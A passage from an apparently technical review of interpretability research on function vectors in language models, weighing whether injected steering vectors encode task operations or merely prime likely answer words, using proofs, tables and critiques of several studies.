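Now add up the margins over all queries. Each word's boost appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_x m(x) = \sum_x m_0(x) + \sum_w b(w) - \sum_w b(w) = \sum_x m_0(x)$$

A fixed prior can raise the margin on some queries only by lowering it on others, so the total stays the same. If the model favors the rival on average, that total is negative, and at least one query must have a negative margin, and therefore a wrong answer, whatever fixed prior is added.

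For the week, let the task be to name the previous day, with the next day as the rival. Suppose that the unsteered model favours the next day by 2 logits after every query. To answer "Tuesday" correctly, the prior has to favour Monday over Wednesday by more than 2. To answer "Thursday" correctly, it has to favour Wednesday over Friday by more than 2. Continuing in steps of two days gives

$$b(\text{Mon}) > b(\text{Wed})+2 > b(\text{Fri})+4 > b(\text{Sun})+6 > b(\text{Tue})+8 > b(\text{Thu})+10 > b(\text{Sat})+12 > b(\text{Mon})+14$$

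which is impossible.

The proof guarantees only that a fixed prior fails on one day. In principle, the prior could beat this particular rival on the other six, but it would have to favor some days heavily over others. With steps of 2.1 logits, Monday ends up 10.5 logits above Thursday. After "Friday", the model would then answer "Monday" instead of "Thursday" unless Thursday was originally about 36,000 times as likely as Monday. In practice, a fixed prior should get far fewer than six days right.

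The argument also applies to each closed loop separately. Steps of two divide the twelve months into two loops of six, so if the model prefers the next month on average in each loop, a fixed prior must give the wrong answer for at least one month in each. When the task is antonyms and the rival is copying, each pair of words is its own loop. If the model prefers copying on average in every pair, a fixed prior can give the right answer for at most one word of each pair, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

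GPT-J's accuracy of 48.2% with the antonym vector is just below that limit, so overall accuracy doesn't help here. Counting the pairs that GPT-J gets right in both directions with the vector would be more informative.

Letting the strength of the prior vary with the query, as in $k(x)\,g(y)$ with $k(x)\ge 0$, doesn't help much. If the unsteered model prefers the rival on every query, each correct answer requires $g(r(x)) > g(q(x))$. Adding these inequalities over the loop gives the same total on both sides, so they can't all hold. This argument doesn't work if the model prefers the rival only on average.

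A researcher could easily apply the proof to GPT-J by recording the logits of both neighbouring days on seven bare prompts, adding up the margins, and checking whether the previous-item vector gets all seven days right. Todd and colleagues report neither these logits nor the accuracy for each day. Their sample outputs show that the unsteered GPT-J ranks Tuesday above Sunday after "Monday", but not whether it ranks the next day above the previous one after the other six days.

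### A rule against copying

A vector could escape part of this argument by discouraging repetition as well as favouring the answer class. The logits would then change by

$$b(y) - c\cdot\mathbf 1[y=x]$$

where $\mathbf 1[y=x]$ equals 1 if the answer repeats the query and 0 otherwise. This is no longer a fixed prior, because the penalized word depends on the query. But it contains no operation either, since "don't repeat the question" applies to all tasks alike.

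Escaping repetition matters because the unsteered GPT-J repeats the query in four of the seven samples. If the vector stopped the model from repeating "Sunday", its next choice might well be "Monday". A general preference for items in sequences, combined with a rule against copying, could produce the whole next-item column. The antonym results have the same weakness, since "cold" is a likely second choice if the model can't repeat "hot".

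A rule against copying the query can't explain success on the previous-item task when the rival answer is the next item. Neither answer repeats the query, so the copying penalty cancels out of the margin and leaves the total unchanged. This makes the previous-item task a better test than antonyms. If one vector got a whole cycle right when the model without the vector favors the other answers, that would rule out both a fixed prior and a fixed prior combined with a rule against copying.

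### The first and the last in a list

Todd and colleagues ran their composition experiments for a different purpose, but the experiments include another test with shared answer words. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to name the capital of the first country and another is to name the capital of the last. The same capitals are possible answers to both. Two simpler tasks are to copy the first country or the last.

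They built a vector for the last country's capital without using any demonstrations of that task:

$$v^* = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

If the lists are in random order, each word is the answer as often in one copying task as in the other. Subtracting one vector from the other should therefore remove any preference for those words and leave what distinguishes "last" from "first". The table gives accuracy at naming the last country's capital over all queries, including those the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

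| Model | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |

A vector that only favoured capitals would leave the model to choose among the countries in the list. With five countries, a random choice would be right 20% of the time, well below the 91% and 94% in the largest model. But the model may favour the last country just because it is closest to the end of the prompt. The paper doesn't report how often the model names the last country's capital when the first-capital vector is added by itself, which would reveal such a bias. Composition also works badly on some tasks, such as translating the last word of a list into French, where the composed vectors score only 6%, 12% and 17% in the three models.

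### Two labels and an unfamiliar rule

When the model has to infer a new rule from the examples, the results fit the priming reading better. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks whose answer is always 0 or 1. In one, the answer is 1 if a string of letters has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. A vector that conveyed only the two labels should give LLaMA 7B chance accuracy, about 50%.

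The researchers compared task vectors, taken from the last position of the prompt, with the states at the answer positions in the demonstrations. They copied these answer states into a prompt with the same number of demonstrations but random answers.

| Answer is 1 if | Real demonstrations | Average task vector | Answer states |
|---|---|---|---|
| a string of a's and b's has more than 5 characters | 78% | 61% | 66% |
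| a string of any letters has more than 5 characters | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| a digit is at least 5 | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| $y\ge x$ for two numbers, 8 demonstrations | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| $y\ge x$ for two numbers, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 56% | 61% |

On four of the five rows, the task vector recovers less than half of the advantage over guessing. The answer states do better on those rows, so the middle layers hold usable information about the rule, but most of it isn't in the single state at the end of the prompt. On the digit task, however, the averaged task vector recovers nearly all of a small advantage and does slightly better than the answer states, contrary to the paper's summary that the answer states always do better.

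Zheng and colleagues used the same kind of patch for capitals, and it worked about as well as real demonstrations. The contrast with the poor result on long strings fits Todd and colleagues' view that a function vector refers to a procedure the model already has. LLaMA 7B has presumably learned to name capitals, but it has no ready-made procedure for answering 1 to long strings. On that view, the poor result sets a limit on what a vector can carry and doesn't show that the capitals vector works by priming. Priming explains the difference equally well, since the model associates Peru with Lima but not long strings with the digit 1.

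### The same operation with other symbols

The reverse test changes the answer words and keeps the operation. If a vector specifies "go back one step", it should make the model answer "i" when given "j", even if the vector was extracted from examples with integers. A vector that only made certain integers more likely would not help with letters.

Llama 3.1 8B has a mechanism that such a vector could use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when the model is asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 to February. The model uses the same mechanism, centred on 28 neurons in layer 18, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the model's state from a months question into a sum, the model gave the expected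 number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

Replacing only the part of the state that holds the number of steps, before layer 18, produced the expected answer more than 95% of the time on months, weekdays and hours. Changing "two months after" to "six months after" leads to a different month for each starting point, while the twelve possible answers stay the same, so a fixed prior over months could not have this effect. A small part of the residual stream at the last token can therefore specify an operation.

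These prompts give the number of steps in words, though, and Feucht and colleagues did not extract function vectors. A next-item vector might set the same variable to 1, or it might work differently. If it sets this variable, a vector made only from days should also work on months. The mixed demonstrations of Todd and colleagues can't test this, because every kind of sequence goes into the same vector.

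*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* comes closer to such a transfer, in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It uses three sets of 16 symbols: the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The operations are successor, predecessor and reflection, which swaps the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. For each symbol $x$ in one set, the study takes the difference between the model's states under two operations,

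$$\Delta(x) = h(\text{predecessor},x) - h(\text{successor},x)$$

and adds it to the state for a different symbol in another set, five places further along. The difference for the integer 3, for example, goes to the letter "i" in a prompt that asks for the successor. The model should then move from "j" towards "h". The shift of five places is a good precaution, because simply carrying over the answer's position would lead to "c", the counterpart of 2.

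The study specified 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbol sets and operations in advance and tested them on two separately prepared sets of prompts. The only combination that passed both times was the change from successor to predecessor between integers and letters, with one of the two wordings. On average, the intervention moved the model's preference between the two answers 55% of the way from the successor to the predecessor. Random vectors of the same length moved it about 3% of the way.

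The more demanding control used a difference between the wrong pair of operations and still moved the preference by about 29%, so around half of the effect didn't depend on having the right operation. Part of that may come from the scoring, which compares the predecessor's answer with the successor's. A vector that only disrupted the successor operation would improve the score without specifying the predecessor operation. The remaining 27 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 34) did depend on the operation, with 37 points in one direction of transfer and 16 in the other.

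Failure to transfer only partly explains the low pass rate. In the second set of prompts, the model performed the tasks accurately enough for only six of the 36 combinations to qualify, and three of those passed. One of the three was again successor to predecessor between integers and letters, but with the other wording, which hadn't passed the first time. No combination involving binary strings or reflection passed both times. The paper has one author and tests one model. Its replication reran the selected combination with different software, which checks the code but adds no new data.

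This is modest evidence that a difference between operations can carry over to new answer words. It is weaker evidence about function vectors, because the study computed a separate difference for each symbol. Injecting the average of those differences across all 16 symbols would test whether one fixed vector is enough.

### Negation

When one answer is right for most queries, even high accuracy is little evidence of whether a function vector encodes the task or only makes that answer more likely. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted function vectors for two tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3 4B. The first is to find the negation word in a sentence ("not", "no" or "n't"), and the second is to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope includes everything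 after "I do".

At the best layers, the vectors for finding the negation word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. The vectors for scope reached between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the output format. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, as in the main experiments of Todd and colleagues. Yanaka and Yamamoto conclude that faithful vectors form for negation words, while vectors for scope are harder to extract.

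The first conclusion is doubtful. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J gets 62.0% of the sentences right and Qwen3 gets 64.3%, while always answering "not" would get 64.7%. If the models mostly answer "not", the filter keeps mostly sentences for which "not" is right, and a vector that only made "not" more likely could score 90%.

Promoting the same words every time would not help a vector find the scope, because the answer is a different string of words in each sentence. The priming reading therefore predicts the contrast between the two tasks. The contrast could also have other causes, since two of the three formats require answers of several words, and the models often fail at the task even with demonstrations. But the vectors also did poorly in the third format, which requires only the last word of the scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto could check the result for negation words by scoring the sentences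 with "no" and "n't" separately, since a vector that only promotes "not" would get all of them wrong.

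## Whether the effect carries over to new text and new formats

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences, unlike the lists of word pairs used to produce them. But if a sentence already favours the right answer over others of its kind, this success doesn't show whether the vector encodes the task or only makes certain answer words more likely.

### Ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues inserted query words into sentences and let GPT-J continue them. They added the function vector at the last token of the sentence and at every token the model generated. An answer counted as right if it appeared among the first five generated tokens. The table gives the accuracy with the vector, followed in brackets by the accuracy without it.

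| Sentence | Antonym | French | Past tense | Plural | Capitalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2% (1.5%) | 51.2% (0.0%) | 49.3% (0.0%) | 82.9% (0.0%) | 94.3% (5.6%) |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7% (0.3%) | 41.7% (0.1%) | 67.2% (0.1%) | 72.2% (0.0%) | 84.5% (3.7%) |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1% (0.0%) | 19.0% (0.0%) | 16.1% (0.7%) | 36.0% (0.0%) | 76.1% (12.5%) |
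| A sentence about looking up "x" in a dictionary | 46.0% (2.7%) | 45.6% (0.1%) | 55.8% (0.0%) | 81.1% (0.0%) | 97.8% (6.8%) |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7% (2.4%) | 44.2% (0.3%) | 57.2% (0.0%) | 77.0% (0.3%) | 81.5% (5.5%) |

Some of these figures are higher than those on bare prompts, where the same method got 19.7% of past tenses and 47.0% of plurals right. The sentences may help, but the scoring is also more lenient. On a bare prompt the first token has to be right, while here the model has five tokens to produce the answer, and the vector is applied at each one. This would help a vector that only made past-tense verbs more likely as much as one that specified the past tense.

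The most informative result comes from using the antonym vector on the sentence that calls for a synonym. The vector changes GPT-J's answer for "erroneous" from "wrong" to "correct", and for "injure" from "harm" to "heal". Synonyms and antonyms belong to the same answer class, so an equal boost to all adjectives would leave "wrong" ahead of "correct". A rule against repeating the query, which might explain "cold" after "hot" on a bare prompt, doesn't explain these changes, because GPT-J wasn't repeating the query without the vector.

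An unequal boost could favour "correct" over "wrong", but after "accurate" it would then favour the synonym over the antonym. If the queries came in such pairs and GPT-J always ranked the synonym above the antonym, the 50% limit for antonyms on bare prompts would apply here too. The measured 52.7%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, is too close to that limit to settle the question.

The translation results are easier to explain by priming. GPT-J presumably associates "link" with "lien" more than with any other French word, so a general push towards French could be enough to produce the right answer. The completions often continue in French after the answer, and Todd and colleagues remark that the vector has captured more than the task in its demonstrations. In one of their examples, GPT-J defines "daily" as "every day" without the vector and outputs "tous les jours" with it. That is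 a translation of the definition, whereas the usual translation of "daily" is "quotidien". The vector seems to have made the model continue in French, rather than specifically translate the query.

The low score of 19.0% after "When I think of x, I usually" may reflect the scoring more than the vector. GPT-J tends to write "think of" before the answer, which uses up two of the five tokens. French words probably also take more tokens than English ones in GPT-J's vocabulary, so the five tokens may run out before the word is complete. Past tenses and plurals also score low with this sentence, while antonyms reach 61.1%.

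To test the vector for capitals, Todd and colleagues used three other sentences and let the model generate ten tokens. Adding the vector raised accuracy from 3.9% to 56.7% after "A couple of years ago I visited x, and", from 23.2% to 70.4% after "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit", and from 7.4% to 72.4% after "When you think of x,". Priming could produce all of these gains, because each sentence names one country and each country has one capital. It could also explain why GPT-J names Florence as the place to visit in Italy without the vector and Rome with it, if the vector makes capitals more likely and not cities in general.

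One completion fits the priming reading less well. After a sentence about visiting Grenada, the steered model writes "I was in the capital, St. George's". The demonstrations contain names of capitals but not the word "capital", so a preference for the demonstrated kind of answer wouldn't directly explain why the model writes that word before the city's name. But this is a single example, and "the capital" is a natural way to introduce a little-known city.

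The plural and capitalization results do little to decide between the readings. As on bare prompts, a preference for plural nouns may be enough to produce the right plurals. A preference for capitalized words, plus the usual tendency to repeat a word from the text, would produce most of the capitalization results. For all of these tasks, a good control would inject a vector from another task and count how often the right answer still appears within five tokens.

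### Other layouts and conflicting demonstrations

Todd and colleagues also changed the labels and punctuation of the demonstration format. They took vectors from prompts with "Q:" and "A:" and injected them into prompts with 20 other layouts, which used, for example, "input" and "output", "x" and "f(x)", or an arrow. Over the six main tasks, the vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% on prompts without demonstrations and from 32.3% to 76.2% on shuffled-label prompts.

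The vectors reached 57.5% and 90.8% with the original layout, so changing the layout lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy on prompts without demonstrations also varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. Neither a list of favoured answers nor an operation should depend on whether the answer label is "A:" or "output:". GPT-J may be less likely to give a one-word answer after some labels, which would lower accuracy whatever the vector contains.

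Hendel and colleagues made the test harder by giving the model a vector and a prompt for different tasks. The demonstrations showed one task, and they replaced the state at the final arrow with a task vector from another. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations. The right-hand column shows how often the model performed the vector's task.

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the injected vector | Demonstrated task, no injection | Vector's task, after injection |
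|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations. This shows where the model stores the information, but only one row provides much evidence about what kind of information it is. "Going" is the only "-ing" form of "go", so a preference for "-ing" forms would be enough to produce the answer in the last row.

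The first row is weaker evidence that the vector encodes a task than it first appears. The model usually answers "C" to "c", whereas it should answer "D" if the demonstrations still conveyed "next letter" and the vector added only a preference for upper case. But replacing the state erases whatever the early layers had stored there about the next letter, so the query "c" and a preference for upper-case letters might well be enough to produce "C".

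The list tasks share their answer words, so a fixed preference for some words could not make the model pick the first item in list after list. The 78% is therefore good evidence against the view that the vector only makes certain answer words more likely. However, the model might choose the first item by default if it loses the information that it should choose the last. Demonstrating the first-item task and injecting the vector for the last-item task would test this.

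### Rewording the template

Nadaf ran a much larger transfer test in the six models whose vectors decoded mostly to fragments. Each task had eight templates, and applying a vector from each template to the other seven gives 56 directed pairs per task and 4,032 across all tasks and models. The table shows results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the nine tasks where vectors averaged at least 10% accuracy in their own template.

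| Task | Same template | Other templates | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% | +0.7 |
| Synonyms | 35.7% | 31.6% | −4.1 |
| Capitals | 66.5% | 63.2% | −3.3 |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% | −17.6 |
| Object colour | 35.7% | 36.5% | +0.8 |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% | −9.9 |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% | +4.2 |
| Capitalization | 41.3% | 34.8% | −6.5 |
| First letter | 35.7% | 34.0% | −1.7 |

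The average loss is about four points. Nadaf attributes the large loss on Spanish to a few templates whose vectors were weak to begin with. More generally, a vector's accuracy in its own template predicts its accuracy elsewhere, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 depending on the model. It made no detectable difference whether the two templates were in the same style, such as two questions, or different styles, such as a question and a line that looks like program code.

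Nadaf infers that function vectors capture an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on the wording. The transfers are compatible with that, but also with simpler explanations. All eight templates for capitals have the same answers, so a vector that only made those answers more likely would also transfer between them, as would one that only made the model answer immediately. Injecting the antonym vector into a template for capitals would show how much of the improvement is specific to the task.

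Steering also worked best on tasks the models could already partly do without it. The correlation between accuracy without demonstrations and steering accuracy was 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf takes this to mean that the vectors redirect existing abilities rather than add new ones, an assumption that both readings share.

### What cosine similarity predicts

We might expect a vector to transfer well if it points in nearly the same direction as the target template's own vector. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. Nadaf used it to predict transfer accuracy in a regression of the form

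$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,(\text{average for the task}) + c\,\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors from the two templates. The task average alone explained 40% to 59% of the variance in accuracy. Adding the cosine explained at most another 1.1 percentage points, in the instruction-tuned Llama, where the total rose from 51.2% to 52.3%.

In a preliminary study with three tasks, more similar vectors seemed to transfer worse (a correlation of −0.572), but this result came from mixing one task on which steering worked with two on which it hardly did. With 12 tasks, the overall correlation is between −0.20 and 0.13, depending on the model.

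Nadaf also counts many cases in which two vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.80 but the transfer accuracy is below 40%. Task difficulty could explain some of these cases, because vectors that reach only 20% in their own template will stay below 40% in others, however similar they are. Dividing the transfer accuracy by the accuracy of the target template's own vector would separate the effect of similarity from the difficulty of the task.

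The regression also can't show what happens to vectors that are very different from one another. Rewording "The capital of {X} is" as a question doesn't change the language, the answers or the need to produce a word. If most of the resulting vectors are fairly similar, the cosine between them won't vary enough to predict much.

### From open-ended questions to multiple choice

A larger change of format does produce very different vectors. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven concepts, including antonyms, categories, causes and effects, and plurals, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each concept appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language (usually French), and English multiple-choice prompts. In the multiple-choice version of antonyms, the model sees a word such as "unveil"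 with four options and must answer with the letter for "conceal".

Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average cosine similarity within a question type was 0.90, so the vectors grouped much more by question type than by concept.

The priming reading seems to predict this grouping by format, since the answers are words in one format and letters in the other. But Opiełka and colleagues also tried multiple-choice prompts in which the model had to write out the chosen word, and the vectors still grouped by format. So the vectors don't differ mainly in which answers they make likely. The task reading doesn't easily explain the grouping either, unless we count "choose the antonym from this list" as a different operation from "give the antonym". That distinction is defensible,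 because choosing from a list requires the model to compare options that an open-ended prompt doesn't contain.

Written instructions are another change of format, and the heads that matter most for instruction vectors are also mostly different from those for demonstration vectors, with only 4 of 20 in common in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 of 20 in Llama 3.2 3B, according to *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

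### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way in every format. For each head they recorded the output $a_i$ on each of 1,050 prompts, 50 for every combination of concept and format, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. A head scores highly if prompts about the same concept give similar outputs whatever their format:

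$$\text{score} = \rho\Big(\cos(a_i,a_j),\; \mathbf 1[c_i = c_j]\Big)_{i<j}$$

Here $c_i$ is the concept of prompt $i$, the indicator is 1 when two prompts share a concept and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. There are about 550,000 pairs. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

These heads lie in much the same layers as the function-vector heads, but the two sets barely overlap. In each of the four models, the top five heads of each kind had none in common, and the top 20 shared between zero and four. Concept vectors depend less on the question type, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a type, compared with 0.90 for function vectors. This is partly because the researchers chose the heads for this property, so steering is a more independent test.

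For the steering test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one concept followed by two English-to-French translations. The models tend to translate the query, and the injected vector is supposed to make them apply the first concept instead. When the query is "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without steering gives a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability from antonym vectors extracted from prompts in three formats.

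| Format of the extraction prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 points, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector is slightly stronger than the concept vector when the formats match. When they don't, "sweet" is no longer among the function vector's five largest gains, while the concept vector still adds 35 to 54 points. This is a single query, but Opiełka and colleagues report the same pattern more widely. In all four models, changing the extraction format affected the output probabilities less for concept vectors than for function vectors, and function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched.

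The middle row suggests that the French function vector carries some information about antonyms. "Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". A general preference for French would have favoured "salé" at least as much, since "salé" was already the most likely answer. A fixed bias towards "sucré" could produce the same result for one query, so the full set of French antonyms and translations would be a better test.

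In the sample prompt that Opiełka and colleagues print, the bracket is already there and the model only has to supply the letter. A vector that simply favoured the coming answers should therefore promote letters, but this one promotes the bracket that comes before them. It looks more like an instruction to answer in multiple-choice style than a list of answers, although that instruction has nothing to do with antonyms.

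Concept vectors do almost nothing on prompts without demonstrations. They can strengthen a concept that the prompt already contains, but they can't introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models do form abstract representations of these concepts, but that other heads drive in-context learning. So the most task-like vectors found in these models don't produce the effect that function vectors are known for.

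Concept vectors are unlikely to succeed on mixed prompts only by favouring English. In the original experiment, that alone would help with every concept, because the right answer is English and the main competing answer is French. But in a variant where the demonstrations show Spanish antonyms followed by translations from Spanish to English, concept vectors from English prompts still push the model towards the Spanish antonym. The vectors could still be strengthening whichever task came first in the prompt, which could be tested by injecting the concept vector for plurals.

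### Spanish vectors that favour French

Opiełka and colleagues also extracted function vectors from Spanish prompts and injected them into the mixed prompts, whose only foreign language is French. In the larger models, these vectors raised the probability of French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. In the smaller models, the Spanish and French vectors both had a negligible effect. Concept vectors had almost no effect in any model.

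If the vectors encoded only a list of answer words, they should have promoted Spanish words, because the answers in the extraction prompts were Spanish. The same would be expected if they encoded a fully specified task, such as "give the antonym in Spanish". Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the vectors carry a general signal for a foreign language, and the prompt determines which one. On this account, the vectors specify part of the task and the context supplies the rest.

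This might also explain why GPT-J's vectors for French, German and Spanish decode to some of the same odd symbols. But GPT-J's French vector works on bare prompts, where no context indicates the language, so it must also contain something specific to French. The models and methods differ, and a vector could contain both a strong general signal and a weaker specific one.

Shared spellings may account for some of the effect. Many related French and Spanish words begin with the same letters, so a test that checks only the first token could count a Spanish word as French. Comparing complete words, or using a language with a different script, would rule this out.

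### How dissimilar vectors can have similar effects

The results of Nadaf and of Opiełka and colleagues appear to conflict, since one study finds that vectors transfer easily between templates and the other that they hardly resemble one another across formats. But vectors can be almost orthogonal and still have an important part in common. Suppose that the vector for task $t$ in format $f$ is the sum of a format part and a task part,

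$$v_{t,f} = F_f + T_t$$

and that all these parts are orthogonal to one another. If every format part has squared length $\phi$ and every task part has squared length $\tau$, then

$$\cos(\text{same format, different task}) = \frac{\phi}{\phi+\tau}, \qquad \cos(\text{same task, different format}) = \frac{\tau}{\phi+\tau}$$

The two similarities add up to 1. If vectors for different tasks in the same format have a similarity of 0.90, as the results for Llama 3.1 70B roughly indicate, vectors for the same task in different formats have a similarity of only 0.10. They would be nearly orthogonal even though their task parts are identical.

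Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared representation of the concept should show up in the cosine similarity. In this example it does, but the effect is small, and a large format part could easily hide it. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would remove $F_f$ and show whether the remaining task parts are similar. Injecting only the remainder from multiple-choice prompts would be even more informative, because the bracket might disappear and "sweet" might return.

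Some direct evidence indicates that function-vector heads carry usable information between formats. Opiełka and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on prompts with mismatched demonstrations and replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts in another format. The best head from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended English answer by 23 percentage points on average, and the best head from French prompts raised it by 41 points. The heads with the largest effects were again mostly function-vector heads and were never among the top five concept-vector heads.

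This doesn't show that the shared part is an operation. The options in the multiple-choice prompts come from the answers to other questions about the same concept, so a head could pick up the answer class from them. Replacing heads in the other direction had almost no effect, with gains of at most 2 points on multiple-choice prompts. Making certain answer words more likely couldn't help there, because the right letter varies from question to question. But replacing one head may not be enough to restore multiple-choice performance, whatever that head carries.

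Nadaf's method also makes transfer more likely, because it subtracts much of the template's contribution. Opiełka and colleagues sum head outputs without subtracting anything and multiply the sum by 10 or 15 before injecting it, so if a large part of the sum reflects the prompt's format, that part will have a large effect. The kind of change matters too. Nadaf reworded prompts that all call for the same answer, while multiple choice changes both the answer and the steps needed to find it.

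Vectors can also produce similar behaviour without sharing a component. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour in a model. This makes low cosine similarity weak evidence that two vectors have different effects. It also makes successful transfer weak evidence that they share a component.

### Where in the prompt a usable vector forms

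All these vectors come from the token just before the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to test whether other positions work as well. The researchers took task vectors from the final colon of prompts with demonstrations, and from the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A". They then inserted each vector at the same position in a prompt without demonstrations.

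States from the final colon restored much of the accuracy on 12 of 14 simple tasks, and worked better when more demonstrations preceded them. States from the other positions restored almost nothing on most tasks. Yet a simple linear classifier given the state from any of these positions could identify which of the 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated with almost perfect accuracy. It also did well on a smaller set of tasks with the same vocabulary, so it wasn't relying only on the words.

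The model's states therefore carry information about the task throughout the prompt, but mostly in a form that doesn't make the model perform the task when they are moved to another prompt. The priming reading predicts this pattern, because a preference for capitals would be useful only just before a capital is due. The task reading is also compatible with it, because preparing an operation would serve no purpose before there is anything to apply it to. The test is also harder for the early positions, because a state placed at the "Q" can influence the answer only if later tokens attend to it, while a state placed at the final colon is already where the answer forms. Moving a state from the colon after "Q" to the final colon did restore some of the accuracy.

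The vectors failed on two tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Even after 32 demonstrations, they recovered less than half of the accuracy the demonstrations gave. The possible answers are a few small numbers, and making all of them more likely doesn't help the model choose between them, so a vector that only did this should fail here. The researchers suggest instead that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single state can't set up.

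Another experiment used answers with several parts, with the vector injected only once. When the task was to give the antonyms of three words, the effect could last for the whole answer. When each part required a different task, the effect usually lasted only for the first part. This second result would occur whether the vector encoded only the next operation or just made the next kind of word more likely. The antonym result doesn't show that the vector's own effect lasts longer, because after the first antonym the text itself contains an example of the task.

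When GPT-J completed natural sentences, Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every generated token. This may be why the French vector sometimes turned the rest of the sentence into French. Adding it only once, at the last word of the prompt, would show whether the model stops translating after one word.
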